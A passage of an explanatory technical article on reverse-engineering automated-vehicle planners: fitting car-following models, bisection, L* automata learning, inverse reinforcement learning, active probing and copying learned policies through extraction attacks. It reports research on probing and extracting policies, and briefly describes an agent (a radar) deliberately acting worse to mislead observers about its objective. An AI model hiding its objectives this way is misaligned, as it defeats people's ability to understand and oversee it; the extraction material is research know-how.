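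Manufacturers publish some of the numbers. Raju and colleagues collected gap settings from owners' manuals and manufacturers' websites. Nissan gives about 1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds for the Leaf at 100 kilometres per hour, and Hyundai gives four settings between 1 and 2 seconds for the electric Kona. Tesla offers seven settings without stating the distances. But a bystander can't see which setting a driver has chosen, and the choice can more than double the time gap. When Raju and colleagues drove two Leafs in the Netherlands, the car's Eco mode also changed some aspects of how it followed. Recordings of many owners' cars would therefore mix several sets of numbers, and a single fit to all the recordings might not match any of those sets.

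### Hard braking and other misfits

The errors in these studies tend to be largest when a car brakes or accelerates hard. In Gunter and colleagues' tests, sudden dips in speed generally produced the worst fits. The 9.5-metre gap error came from a hybrid that braked well but accelerated weakly, whereas the law responds equally strongly, in opposite directions, to gaps that are too long or too short by the same amount. Wang and colleagues found their largest errors in a 50-second stretch where none of their three fits reproduced the SUV's acceleration.

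Goodall and Lan found a more worrying mismatch in a 2017 Audi Q7. They measured the gap in live traffic with a laser scanner on a tripod inside the car, and took the speed from a smartphone. Their main model was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used description of car-following:

*a* = *a*_max[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + max(0, *τv* + *v*(*v* − *v*_L)/(2√(*a*_max*b*)))

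Here *v*₀ is the speed the driver has set, *a*_max is the maximum acceleration and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. The exponent δ controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its set speed. The desired gap *s*\* grows when the car approaches the one ahead, and the car brakes hard when *s*\* is much larger than the actual gap.

The researchers measured a standstill gap of 3.5 metres, took the 1.8-second time gap from the owner's manual, and chose the remaining values from their observations, an international standard and earlier papers. They compared the model with the Audi over 30 seconds in which the Audi slowed from 22 to 5 metres per second for a queue. The model braked at 4 metres per second squared while the time gap was still just under 3 seconds. The Audi did not brake until the time gap had shrunk to 1.3 seconds, and then braked less hard.

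Anyone who relied on the model would have expected the Audi to leave more room than it did. Changing the parameter values didn't fix this. A higher δ, for example, delayed the braking but also made the model accelerate from a standstill in a way the Audi did not. More recordings would not have helped much either, because the fault was probably in the form of the model.

Published standards are an imperfect guide to that form. The international standard for adaptive cruise control limits automatic braking to an average of 3.5 metres per second squared over two seconds and acceleration to 2.0, but the Audi averaged 2.66 as it passed 30 kilometres per hour.

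### Shuttles and robotaxis

Researchers have started to fit the same kind of law to more highly automated vehicles. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) fits it to shuttles in Lake Nona, Orlando, using data obtained with help from the company Beep. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) fits a five-parameter model to three sets of recordings of automated vehicles, with gap errors under 10% and speed errors under 1%. The errors were larger for human drivers on a ring road. Automated vehicles behave more regularly than human drivers, which makes it easier to work out how they drive.

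*Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) includes public Waymo trajectory data among its tests and fits a single set of parameters to all the car-following episodes in each dataset. One of the five values for the Waymo data is exactly 40, which looks more like the edge of the permitted range than a measurement. The paper also describes the data as "vehicle interactions recorded in autonomous driving environments", so the following car may not be a Waymo. Even a perfect fit to Waymo's own cars would cover only car-following, and not when the car lets someone merge or what it does at a dead traffic light.

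### Finding a threshold

A decision such as whether to let another car merge can be simpler to measure than a gain. Suppose a planner makes room for a merging car whenever the time gap ahead is above some threshold, and an outsider is confident that the threshold lies between 1 and 5 seconds. The outsider can find it by *bisection*, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the result rules out.

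Suppose the true threshold is 2.3 seconds. The outsider stages a merge with a gap of 3 seconds and the car makes room, so the threshold is between 1 and 3. At 2 seconds the car carries on, so the threshold is between 2 and 3. Probes at 2.5, 2.25, 2.375 and 2.3125 narrow the range to between 2.25 and 2.3125. In general, *n* probes shrink a range of 4 seconds to 4/2ⁿ. Five probes leave 0.125 seconds and six leave about 0.06, so getting the range below 0.1 seconds takes six. Stepping through the range in tenths of a second could take about 40 probes.

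The count assumes that the car responds the same way every time. If it doesn't, one misleading response can send the search into the wrong half, and every later probe will be wasted. An outsider could guard against this by repeating each probe ten times and going with the majority, for 60 probes in total. If the car gave its usual response 80% of the time, the majority would be correct about 97% of the time.

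The repeats help less near the threshold, because the car may make room about half the time there. There may then be no sharp threshold, and the outsider would do better to estimate how the chance of making room rises with the gap. Bisection also assumes that the decision changes only once along the range. It would fail on a planner that made room at 1.5 seconds, refused at 2 and made room again at 4. The threshold may also shift with speed or rain, in which case the outsider would have to repeat the search in other conditions.

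When the assumed form is right, far fewer observations are needed. For the toy planner, one steady gap gives *T*, one stopwatch reading behind an obstacle gives *W*, and six merges narrow the range for *G* from 10–50 metres to an interval of less than a metre. These eight observations, if noise-free, would almost completely recover the policy.

### Modes and Angluin's algorithm

Some parts of a planner are easier to describe as a set of modes. During a lane change, a car's next action depends on whether it is waiting, signalling or moving over. Engineers represent this as a *finite state machine*, which has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the output and next state for each state and input. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that recovers such a machine from its responses.

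L* uses two kinds of query, which Frohme (2019) describes in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*. A *membership query* applies a sequence of inputs from a fresh start and records the responses. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed machine always behaves like the real one. If not, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the two differ.

A hypothetical lane-change module has two inputs, "blocked" and "clear", depending on whether the next lane is free. When the input is "clear", the car moves over and the module resets. The car signals at the first "blocked" input, waits at the second and third, and gives up at the fourth, after which the module also resets. The learner knows only the two inputs.

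1. The learner tries both inputs from a fresh start. The car signals if the lane is blocked and moves over if it is clear. This pair of responses identifies the first state.
2. The learner tries both inputs again after each possible first input. After "clear", the responses are the same as at the start, so the learner assumes that the module is back in its first state. After "blocked", the car waits if the lane is blocked again. That is a new pair of responses, so the learner adds a second state.
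3. The learner goes one step further from the second state. After two "blocked" inputs the responses match the second state, and after "blocked" and then "clear" they match the first. With no new responses to explain, the learner proposes a machine with two states, in which the car signals once and then waits for as long as the lane is blocked.
4. An equivalence query returns a counterexample, four "blocked" inputs in a row. The proposed machine waits at the fourth, but the real one gives up.
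5. The learner adds the counterexample and its shorter beginnings to its records. One "blocked" input and two had seemed to lead to the same state, but one more "blocked" input after each now leads to different responses. The learner therefore adds a longer test, two "blocked" inputs in a row, to tell them apart.
6. The learner proposes a new machine, and repeats the process until an equivalence query finds no counterexample.

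The finished table has four different rows, one for each state:

| Inputs so far | Response to "blocked" | Response to "clear" | Second response to "blocked, blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Signals | Moves over | Waits |
| Blocked once | Waits | Moves over | Waits |
| Blocked twice | Waits | Moves over | Gives up |
| Blocked three times | Gives up | Moves over | Signals |

Step 4 is the weak point. Moore's result implies that no finite set of tests can prove that a black box matches a proposed machine, so in practice the learner replaces each equivalence query with many membership queries. A learner that never tried four "blocked" inputs in a row would find no evidence against the two-state machine and would keep it.

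### The lane-change module at Zenseact

Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, tried L* on code that was still in development at Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes automated driving software. The code was a seven-state module that tracks a car's progress through a lane change. A higher-level planner sends it a request to go left, go right or do neither, and the module passes commands to the path-planning software.

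The difficulty was the number of inputs. Besides the three possible requests, the module depended on ten yes-or-no conditions that other parts of the software worked out, which makes 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible inputs. The researchers could rule out half of them, which left 1,536.

L* ran for 13 hours and made about 500,000 membership queries before it ran out of memory. By then it had proposed six machines, the last with eight states, and parts of that one resembled the real module. A second implementation of L* also ran out of memory. Selvaraj and colleagues estimate the number of queries as the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states, which comes to 1,536 × 6³, or about 330,000. (They use six states because two of the seven behave identically from then on.)

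L* succeeded only after the researchers used their knowledge of the code to reduce the number of inputs. They first merged conditions that mattered only in one state, which cut the inputs to 192, but L* still failed. They then studied the decision logic and found that only four combinations of the remaining conditions occurred. Combined with three requests, these gave 12 inputs, and L* learned the module. By the same estimate, this would need only about 2,600 queries.

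A different algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, learned the module from the 1,536 inputs in 68 seconds. It had a big advantage because it could read the module's internal variables and so recognise a state directly. Its first result had 37 states, which a standard procedure reduced to six.

The learned model also contained a bug that the developers already knew about. This is a good sign that the model is faithful to the code, but the researchers confirmed the bug by replaying inputs they knew would trigger it, which is easier than discovering an unknown bug. They describe their checks as rather superficial and note that they chose a single piece of code they already knew well.

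### From software queries to road probes

The failed run at Zenseact averaged about 11 queries a second. If each query were a probe on the road that took ten minutes to arrange and carry out, 500,000 queries would take about nine and a half years without a break.

Much of the difference comes from resets. Every membership query has to begin in the same state, which a program can restore almost instantly. On a road, the test car and all the surrounding vehicles have to return to their starting positions, and a passing cyclist can spoil the attempt. Resets can be slow even in software, for example when a simulator has to restart. Frohme's algorithm needs fewer resets in exchange for longer input sequences.

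Other algorithms need no resets, but they often require that the system can get from any state to any other. Frohme's running example, a coffee machine that breaks permanently if someone presses the button before adding water, does not meet this requirement. A self-driving car that has pulled over and called for help may similarly be stuck until someone comes to get it.

In software, the learner also controls the inputs directly. The learner supplied the answers to the Zenseact module's yes-or-no conditions, whereas someone on the road can only arrange the scene and hope that the car perceives it as intended. Parking a van in the next lane would probably make the car treat that lane as blocked. Getting the planner to request a lane change is harder, unless the outsider is a passenger and can choose a destination that requires one.

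## Inferring what the planner is trying to achieve

Thresholds and modes describe a planner that follows rules. Other planners choose actions by minimising a cost function, and an outsider who recovered that function could predict the car's choices in scenes that nobody has recorded. The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The inverse method works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

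### Fitting weights to trajectories

Most versions assume that the planner maximises a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a path such as progress, comfort and clearance from other vehicles. The outsider chooses the list of features and then looks for the weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the most widely used formula:

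*P*(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · *f*_ζ) / *Z*(θ)

Here ζ is a trajectory, the whole path the car takes, and *f*_ζ is the list of its feature totals, such as seconds of delay and metres of clearance. The trajectory's reward is θ · *f*_ζ, which means multiplying each total by its weight in θ and adding up the results. *Z*(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · *f*) over every trajectory the car could have taken, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is called "maximum entropy" because, among all the probability distributions that match the observed feature totals, it is the one that assumes the least beyond them.

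To fit the weights, the outsider guesses their values and calculates the average feature totals they predict. If the recorded paths keep more clearance than predicted, the outsider raises the weight on clearance. The adjustments stop when the predicted and recorded totals match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The gain is modest, and the study looked at people choosing streets rather than software choosing manoeuvres.

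A small example shows how the formula applies to a planner. A car comes up behind a parked van. It can pass at once with 1 metre of clearance, or wait 2 seconds for an oncoming car to go by and then pass with 1.5 metres. Suppose each metre of clearance is worth *c* points and each second of delay costs *d*. Waiting is then worth 0.5*c* − 2*d* points more than passing at once. If the car waits in 80% of such scenes, the odds of waiting are 4 to 1, so:

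0.5*c* − 2*d* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A real planner may not choose at random. In that case, the 80% mostly reflects differences between scenes that the observer did not measure.

### Many objectives with the same behaviour

The equation for the parked van has two unknowns, so it fits both a planner with *c* = 2.77 and *d* = 0, which gives no weight to delay, and one with *c* = 6.77 and *d* = 1. Recording more cars behind parked vans would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the two planners.

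Ng and Russell identified this ambiguity when they introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every behaviour is optimal, including the one the observer recorded. Hu and colleagues still describe ambiguity as the main issue with the feature-based version that followed in 2004.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, is harmless because it never changes which behaviour is best. (Under the maximum-entropy formula, the multiplier does affect how consistent the choices are. Doubling both *c* and *d* would raise the share of cars that wait from 80% to 94%.) The ambiguity that matters is between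 rewards that imply the same behaviour in the recorded scenes but would imply different behaviour in others.

Some of these rewards look very different from each other. Suppose an objective gives the car 5 extra points for entering a certain junction and takes 5 away when it leaves. The total for any trip that begins and ends elsewhere stays the same, so the car drives as before. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity apart from rewards in situations the agent never reaches. Their proof assumes one fixed environment and an agent that chooses in the partly random way the formula describes.

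### What restores a unique answer

Knowing which features the planner uses helps a lot. An outsider who knew that it used only clearance and delay could immediately rule out the junction bonus, because a weighted sum of those two has no term for entering a junction. But this isn't always enough. In the parked van example, knowing both features still left a line of possible weights.

The outsider also needs scenes with different trade-offs. Suppose that on another street the car must wait only 1 second to gain the same half-metre of clearance, and it waits 95% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1, so 0.5*c* − *d* ≈ 2.94. Subtracting the earlier equation gives *d* ≈ 1.56, and *c* is then about 9.0. For this planner, a metre of clearance is worth nearly 6 seconds of delay.

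Changing how the car responds to its controls can have the same effect. On a dry road, a reward for pressing the brake and a reward for slowing down produce much the same driving, because pressing the brake slows the car. On ice, braking slows the car much less, so the two rewards can produce different driving. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided they differ suitably in what the agent's actions lead to or in how much it discounts the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions for two and three environments.

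These proofs assume complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour in each environment, which no roadside observer has. They also require the environments to be available. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who could impose any dynamics would need few experiments, with the number growing with the logarithm of the problem's size. A person with a simulator that runs the real planner has nearly that much control. An owner has less, but can wait for rain or load the boot, while a bystander can do neither.

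Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it helps to choose which environments to observe an expert in. A learner had 100 small mazes with the same hidden rewards but different walls, and at each step it picked one and watched an expert move through it. When it picked the maze expected to reveal the most about the rewards, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that it had no preference about where it was if it couldn't reach a goal. Watching a car respond to a blocked street might be similarly informative.

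In another of their experiments, learners saw 100 demonstrations and then had to perform in 1,000 unfamiliar environments. The table gives the worst shortfall in reward, multiplied by 100, when the training environments varied unevenly.

| How the learner was trained | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Reward inferred from well-chosen environments | 12.6 |
| Reward inferred from all environments in turn | 19.6 |
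| Behaviour copied from one environment, with no reward | 20.0 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 24.4 |

In experiments by Villin and colleagues, inferring a reward from a single environment did worse than simply copying the behaviour. The inferred reward carried over to new conditions only when the demonstrations came from varied ones, though such transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward at all. The paper also proves that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the old ones revealed, some of the error remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. The experiments used tiny worlds of 20 to 49 states, and the learner knew both the features and how random the expert's choices were.

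Very little data can be enough when the features are known exactly. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) fitted weights to a single demonstrated path of a simulated object moving around obstacles. With these weights, the object still avoided the obstacles and reached its goal from other starting points. But the researchers had produced the demonstration using the same list of features. An older method given the same features failed to learn to avoid obstacles because two of the features conflicted and it couldn't balance them.

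### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity hardly matters to someone who wants to predict the car in familiar traffic. Both candidate planners in the parked-van example wait 80% of the time, so an observer who picked the wrong one would still predict that scene correctly. The ambiguity may not matter to a competitor copying the car either. As Ziebart and colleagues explain, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a copy that matches the original's feature totals earns as much reward as the original, whatever the true weights are.

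The difference between the two planners matters once conditions change. Suppose the half-metre of extra clearance now requires a 10-second wait. The planner that ignores delay still waits 80% of the time, while the one with *c* = 6.77 and *d* = 1 waits about once in 750 scenes. An attacker relying on the car to wait would do very well or very badly, depending on whether they had picked the right planner. A manufacturer using the same priorities in a lorry would run the same risk.

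Privacy researchers treat recovering an agent's reward as an attack in itself. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) warns that an observer who knows the reward could manipulate the agent into undesired behaviour. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) reconstructs rewards from policies trained with privacy techniques and concludes that the techniques fail to protect them. It measures success by the distance between the recovered and original rewards. This measure is slightly awkward because potential shaping can make two rewards look very different without changing any behaviour.

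An agent can also hide its objective on purpose. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) describe a radar that makes slightly worse choices to mislead an adversary probing it. The idea is harder to recommend for cars, because a car that did this would have to drive a little worse than it could around people.

### When the planner has no such objective

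Some driving planners do maximise a reward. The planner in *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) has a single reward function covering both the choice of manoeuvre and the path. The researchers used the maximum-entropy method to set this function from human driving, and the result beat an expert's manual tuning. An outsider who applied the same method to that planner's own driving would at least be trying to recover a reward function that exists.

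The planner in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) also picks the path with the highest reward, but a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving computes that reward, based on how human-like each path is. The network stores no weight on comfort or clearance. An outsider could still fit such weights and might get decent predictions, but the weights would summarise the network's behaviour in the recorded scenes and might not hold in others.

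The toy planner doesn't optimise anything; it follows a fixed rule to wait 8 seconds behind an obstacle. Inverse reinforcement learning would still return reward weights for it, because the method finds the best-fitting weights whether or not the planner uses any. The fit might treat the wait as a preference for caution that outweighs 8 seconds of delay, and so predict a shorter wait when the next lane is wide and empty, although the planner would still wait 8 seconds. Absolute rules cause a related problem. If a car never crosses a solid line, we can't tell from the records whether crossing is banned or just carries a very large penalty. The car's behaviour would differ between the two only in a scene where crossing had a very large benefit.

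Hidden inputs can also make the method infer the wrong weights. For the Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin, it would probably have inferred too low a weight on stop arms and too high a weight on progress, because it would have missed the remote agent's answer that caused the car to pass.

A planner that only roughly maximises its reward is a milder problem. Villin and colleagues prove that their results still hold in that case, with an extra error proportional to how far the planner falls short of optimal behaviour. Testing the fitted weights on new kinds of scene gives some protection against the worse cases, since a fit to a planner with no objective is likely to fail on them.

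Researchers have already fitted rewards to recordings of automated vehicles, though not to expose a company's planner. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) built a new planner using the track labelled as the self-driving car in about 10,000 scenes from Waymo's open dataset. It chose those tracks because they contain no aggressive or unsafe driving. It also left out moments when the car averaged less than 3 metres per second, so the fitted reward would reveal little about how the car creeps, waits and yields. *ReMAV* (2023), which is closer to reverse-engineering, fits a reward model to recorded trajectories of a vehicle under test and uses the model to look for situations where the vehicle is likely to fail.

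### Probing a driver on purpose

All of these fits use whatever driving the recordings happen to contain. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had a simulated automated car provoke informative behaviour instead. Their car wanted to know whether a nearby human driver was attentive or distracted. It began with a probability for each type and updated it after every action the human took:

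*b*_new(φ) ∝ *b*_old(φ) × *P*(*u*_H | *x*, *u*_R, φ)

Here φ is the driver's type, and *b*(φ) is the probability the car currently assigns to it. The last term is the probability that a driver of type φ would take the action *u*_H, given the positions and speeds *x* of both vehicles and the car's own action *u*_R. The sign ∝ means the car rescales the results to add up to one. To get the last term, the researchers fitted a reward to human driving in a simulator by inverse reinforcement learning. They then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

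The car chose its own actions to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. It measured uncertainty by entropy, *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(φ) log *b*(φ), which is zero when the car is sure of the type and highest when all types are equally likely. At each step, it predicted how each type of driver would react to a possible plan and worked out how far those reactions would change its probabilities. It then picked the plan that maximised the expected value of

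*H*(*b*_old) − *H*(*b*_new) + λ*r*_goal

The last term is the car's ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much it counts. Maximising this sum led the car to edge into the human's lane, brake in front of them or creep into a junction, though nobody had programmed those moves. As in bisection, the plans work because the car picks the test whose result is most likely to separate the remaining possibilities.

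In simulation, where the humans behaved exactly as the car's model assumed, probing gave more accurate probabilities than passive watching in all three situations, and passive watching sometimes settled on the wrong type. Sadigh and colleagues then tested eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator, asking them either to watch the road or to play a game on a phone. Averaged over probing and passive drives, the car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing raised the estimate for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones. The differences were statistically significant, but repeated drives by eight young people are a small basis for claims about drivers in general.

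The car also had to limit its probing. When drivers were distracted, it retreated to its own lane or backed away from the junction. Sadigh and colleagues list other limits, including that a driver's type may change during the encounter and that a defensive driver may become aggressive when probed.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) shows how passive watching can miss what a driver wants. A simulated driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was behind an automated car doing 20. After watching passively for 50 seconds, the car estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.9, because a driver stuck behind another vehicle looks like one who wants to go at that speed. When the car alternated watching with probing, its estimate was 23.6.

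Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, add a limit on the risk a probe may create, again in simulation. Human drivers seem to probe each other too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, fitted rewards to recorded human lane changes. Including rewards for exchanging information with the other driver cut the error in predicting mandatory lane changes by up to 20%. Rewards for finding out about the other driver contributed more than those for signalling one's own intentions.

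### Probing an automated car

Applying this method to an automated car is an extrapolation from studies of human drivers, and no published study appears to have tried it. Gunter and colleagues varied a lead car's speed to reveal the gains of cruise control, but they fixed the speed profiles in advance instead of choosing each one from the results so far. The closest precedent may be the simulation by Wang, Lyu and Dolan, because the "human" they probed was a very simple piece of software, the Intelligent Driver Model. Its formula is much like the one Goodall and Lan compared with an Audi's cruise control.

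In a hypothetical case, an outsider probing a car has narrowed its planner down to two equally likely candidates, one cautious and one assertive. The cautious planner yields to a nudge with probability 0.9 and the assertive one with probability 0.3, so each yield multiplies the odds in favour of "cautious" by 0.9/0.3 = 3. After one yield, the probability that the planner is cautious is 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and after two it is 90% (9 to 1).

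Now suppose the outsider only watches for a weak cue, such as a slightly long following gap. The cautious planner shows the cue with probability 0.55 and the assertive one with probability 0.45, so each sighting multiplies the odds that the planner is cautious by 1.22. After ten consistent sightings, the probability that it is cautious is about 88%, and an eleventh raises it to just over 90%.

Eleven sightings is an optimistic estimate, because the cautious planner shows the cue only slightly more than half the time and each contrary sighting cancels a consistent one. The outsider needs eleven more consistent sightings than contrary ones, which would take about 110 sightings on average. Measured by entropy, one nudge is expected to remove about 0.30 bits of the outsider's initial 1 bit of uncertainty, about forty times the 0.007 bits expected from one passive sighting.

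Repeating a nudge may add less than this arithmetic suggests, because the calculation treats the two yields as independent. Software with no random element would respond the same way each time to the same scene, so the outsider would learn nothing new from an identical second nudge. For the calculation to hold, the 0.9 and 0.3 would have to describe how often each planner yields across different scenes, and the outsider would have to vary the scene between nudges. The 90% also applies only if the real planner is one of the two candidates. A third planner that yielded to every nudge in light traffic and to none in heavy traffic could easily be mistaken for the cautious one.

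The planner may also change in response to the probing. Li and colleagues note that human drivers may exploit the caution of automated cars, and *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people bullied simulated automated cars for right of way. Repeat offences fell sharply when the cars used a policy that adapted to punish the bullying. With such a policy, an outsider's first probe would change how the car responded to the second.

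## Copying a learned policy by imitation

An outsider can also copy the planner's actions directly, without working out its objective. This is *imitation learning*, which companies already use to train cars on human driving, but here the demonstrations come from another company's software. In simulation, researchers have copied small neural policies very closely. A road vehicle is harder to copy, mainly because an outsider sees only part of its network's input and can't run the network on other situations to see what it would do.

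### Recording, training and correcting

The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, someone collects demonstrations, chooses a network and a measure of error, and then adjusts the network's weights to make the error as small as possible. When the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the error can be a sum of squared differences:

*L*(θ) = Σ ‖π̂_θ(*s*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ‖²

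Here *a*ᵢ is the action the original took in the recorded state *s*ᵢ, and π̂_θ is a copy with weights θ. The copy doesn't need the same internal structure as the original.

Minimising squared error works badly when the original car does different things in similar situations. If the car passes an obstacle on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the rest, the copy with the smallest error steers straight at it. One remedy is to use a network that gives a probability for each action and train it to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

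The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this averaging problem from drift, which is harder to fix. The recordings contain only states that the original reached. If the original always keeps to the middle of its lane, they don't show what it would do half a metre to the left, so a copy that drifts there has no example to follow. The survey therefore recommends testing a copy on whole tasks as well as measuring its error in recorded states.

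Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy for drift called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first copy on recordings of the original.
2. Let the copy drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new copy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

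DAgger was tested on steering in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the demonstrator was a software planner. Someone with a simulator that runs the car's real planner could follow the same steps. A person at the roadside couldn't do step 3, because they can't put a company's car half a metre off the centre of its lane to see how it responds.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a copy makes ten decisions a second and picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.001 in states that the original visits. Suppose also that its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where every action it picks is wrong. The probability that it has made a mistake by step *t* is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summing this over a drive of *T* steps gives the expected number of wrong actions, which is roughly ε*T*²/2 for drives much shorter than 1/ε = 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

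| Length of drive | Steps | Wrong actions if errors stayed separate | Wrong actions if errors compound | Upper limit, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds nearly quadruples the number of wrong actions. The last column shows a general limit that Ross and colleagues give for copies trained only on the original's states. Wrong actions can grow with *T*² in the worst case, where the copy never recovers. That assumption is pessimistic for driving, because a small drift is usually easy to correct.

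DAgger trains the copy to have a low error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. If that error rate, ε, is 0.001, the copy's total penalty over *T* decisions exceeds the original's by at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the original takes over afterwards. With *u* = 5, that limit is 3 over a minute of 600 decisions.

A copied policy's steering errors vary in size, and they can compound. Suppose the copy adds 1 millimetre of sideways error at every step. If the car also corrects 5% of its existing offset at each step, the offset levels off at about 2 centimetres. If the offset instead grows by 5% at each step, the car is 2.6 metres off course after 100 steps, or ten seconds.

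Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this exponential growth can occur even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly. In their worst case, the recordings fit two combinations of demonstrator and physics, and any simple copy that imitates the demonstrator well will destabilise one of them. The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, provided the copy is a smooth function of the current state with at most a fixed amount of random noise.

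The proof depends on the copier not knowing how the system responds to its controls. Outsiders know roughly how a car responds to steering, so copying a real driving policy is probably easier than the proof's worst case, though they know less about how other drivers will react to the copy.

More complicated copies can also do better. Simchowitz and colleagues found less drift in simulation when the copy predicted several actions at a time, and proved that plain cloning works well if the recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. An outsider can build a copy that predicts several actions at a time, but would need probes to put a company's car into more varied states.

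The copy's errors compound only when it does the driving. Someone who wants to predict a real car's next move can give the copy the car's latest position at every step, which keeps the error near ε. Compounding does affect a competitor who wants a working replacement and a saboteur who runs the copy through long simulated drives.

### Guessing the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues presented their 2020 method as the first extraction attack on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their attacker can run the target policy in its normal environment and see every state and action, but cannot see the code, weights or action probabilities.

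The attacker first guesses which algorithm trained the target, because different algorithms tend to produce policies that behave differently. The researchers built a classifier for this using Cart-Pole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the video game Pong. For each task, they trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, including PPO, DQN and ACER, and recorded 50 sequences of 200 actions from each policy, or 12,500 sequences per task. They then trained a recurrent network, which is suited to sequences, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone.

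On Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised 99% of the PPO sequences but only 54% of the ACER ones. The results on Pong were better.

These figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers split the sequences at random and most test sequences came from policies also represented in the training set. But the classifier still averaged between 78% and 80% on new policies trained with different settings. Adding a layer to the targets' networks lowered the average to 71.6%. The classifier had evidently learned something about the algorithms as well as about individual policies.

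### The adversarial copy and its two percentages

The copying step uses *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains two networks against each other. One is the copy. The other, the discriminator, learns to classify state-action pairs as coming from the original or the copy. The copy performs the task repeatedly and receives reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the original's. As the discriminator improves, the copy has to behave more like the original to receive reward.

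The copy trains by acting in the environment, so its training includes the consequences of its own errors. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require querying the original policy about them, but it does require an environment where the copy can practise.

Chen and colleagues trained each copy for 100 rounds and started another cycle if its reward fell short of the original's. In their introduction, they report 100% "performance accuracy" and 97% "behavior fidelity", though both figures need explanation.

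The 100% figure means that a copy earned the same reward as the original. In the plotted example, the first cycle fell short of that reward and the second reached it. The researchers repeated the process 30 times for a PPO policy and a DQN policy. Copies often matched the original's reward when the attacker used the right algorithm, but rarely with the wrong one. The 100% figure therefore describes the best copy after several tries rather than the average copy.

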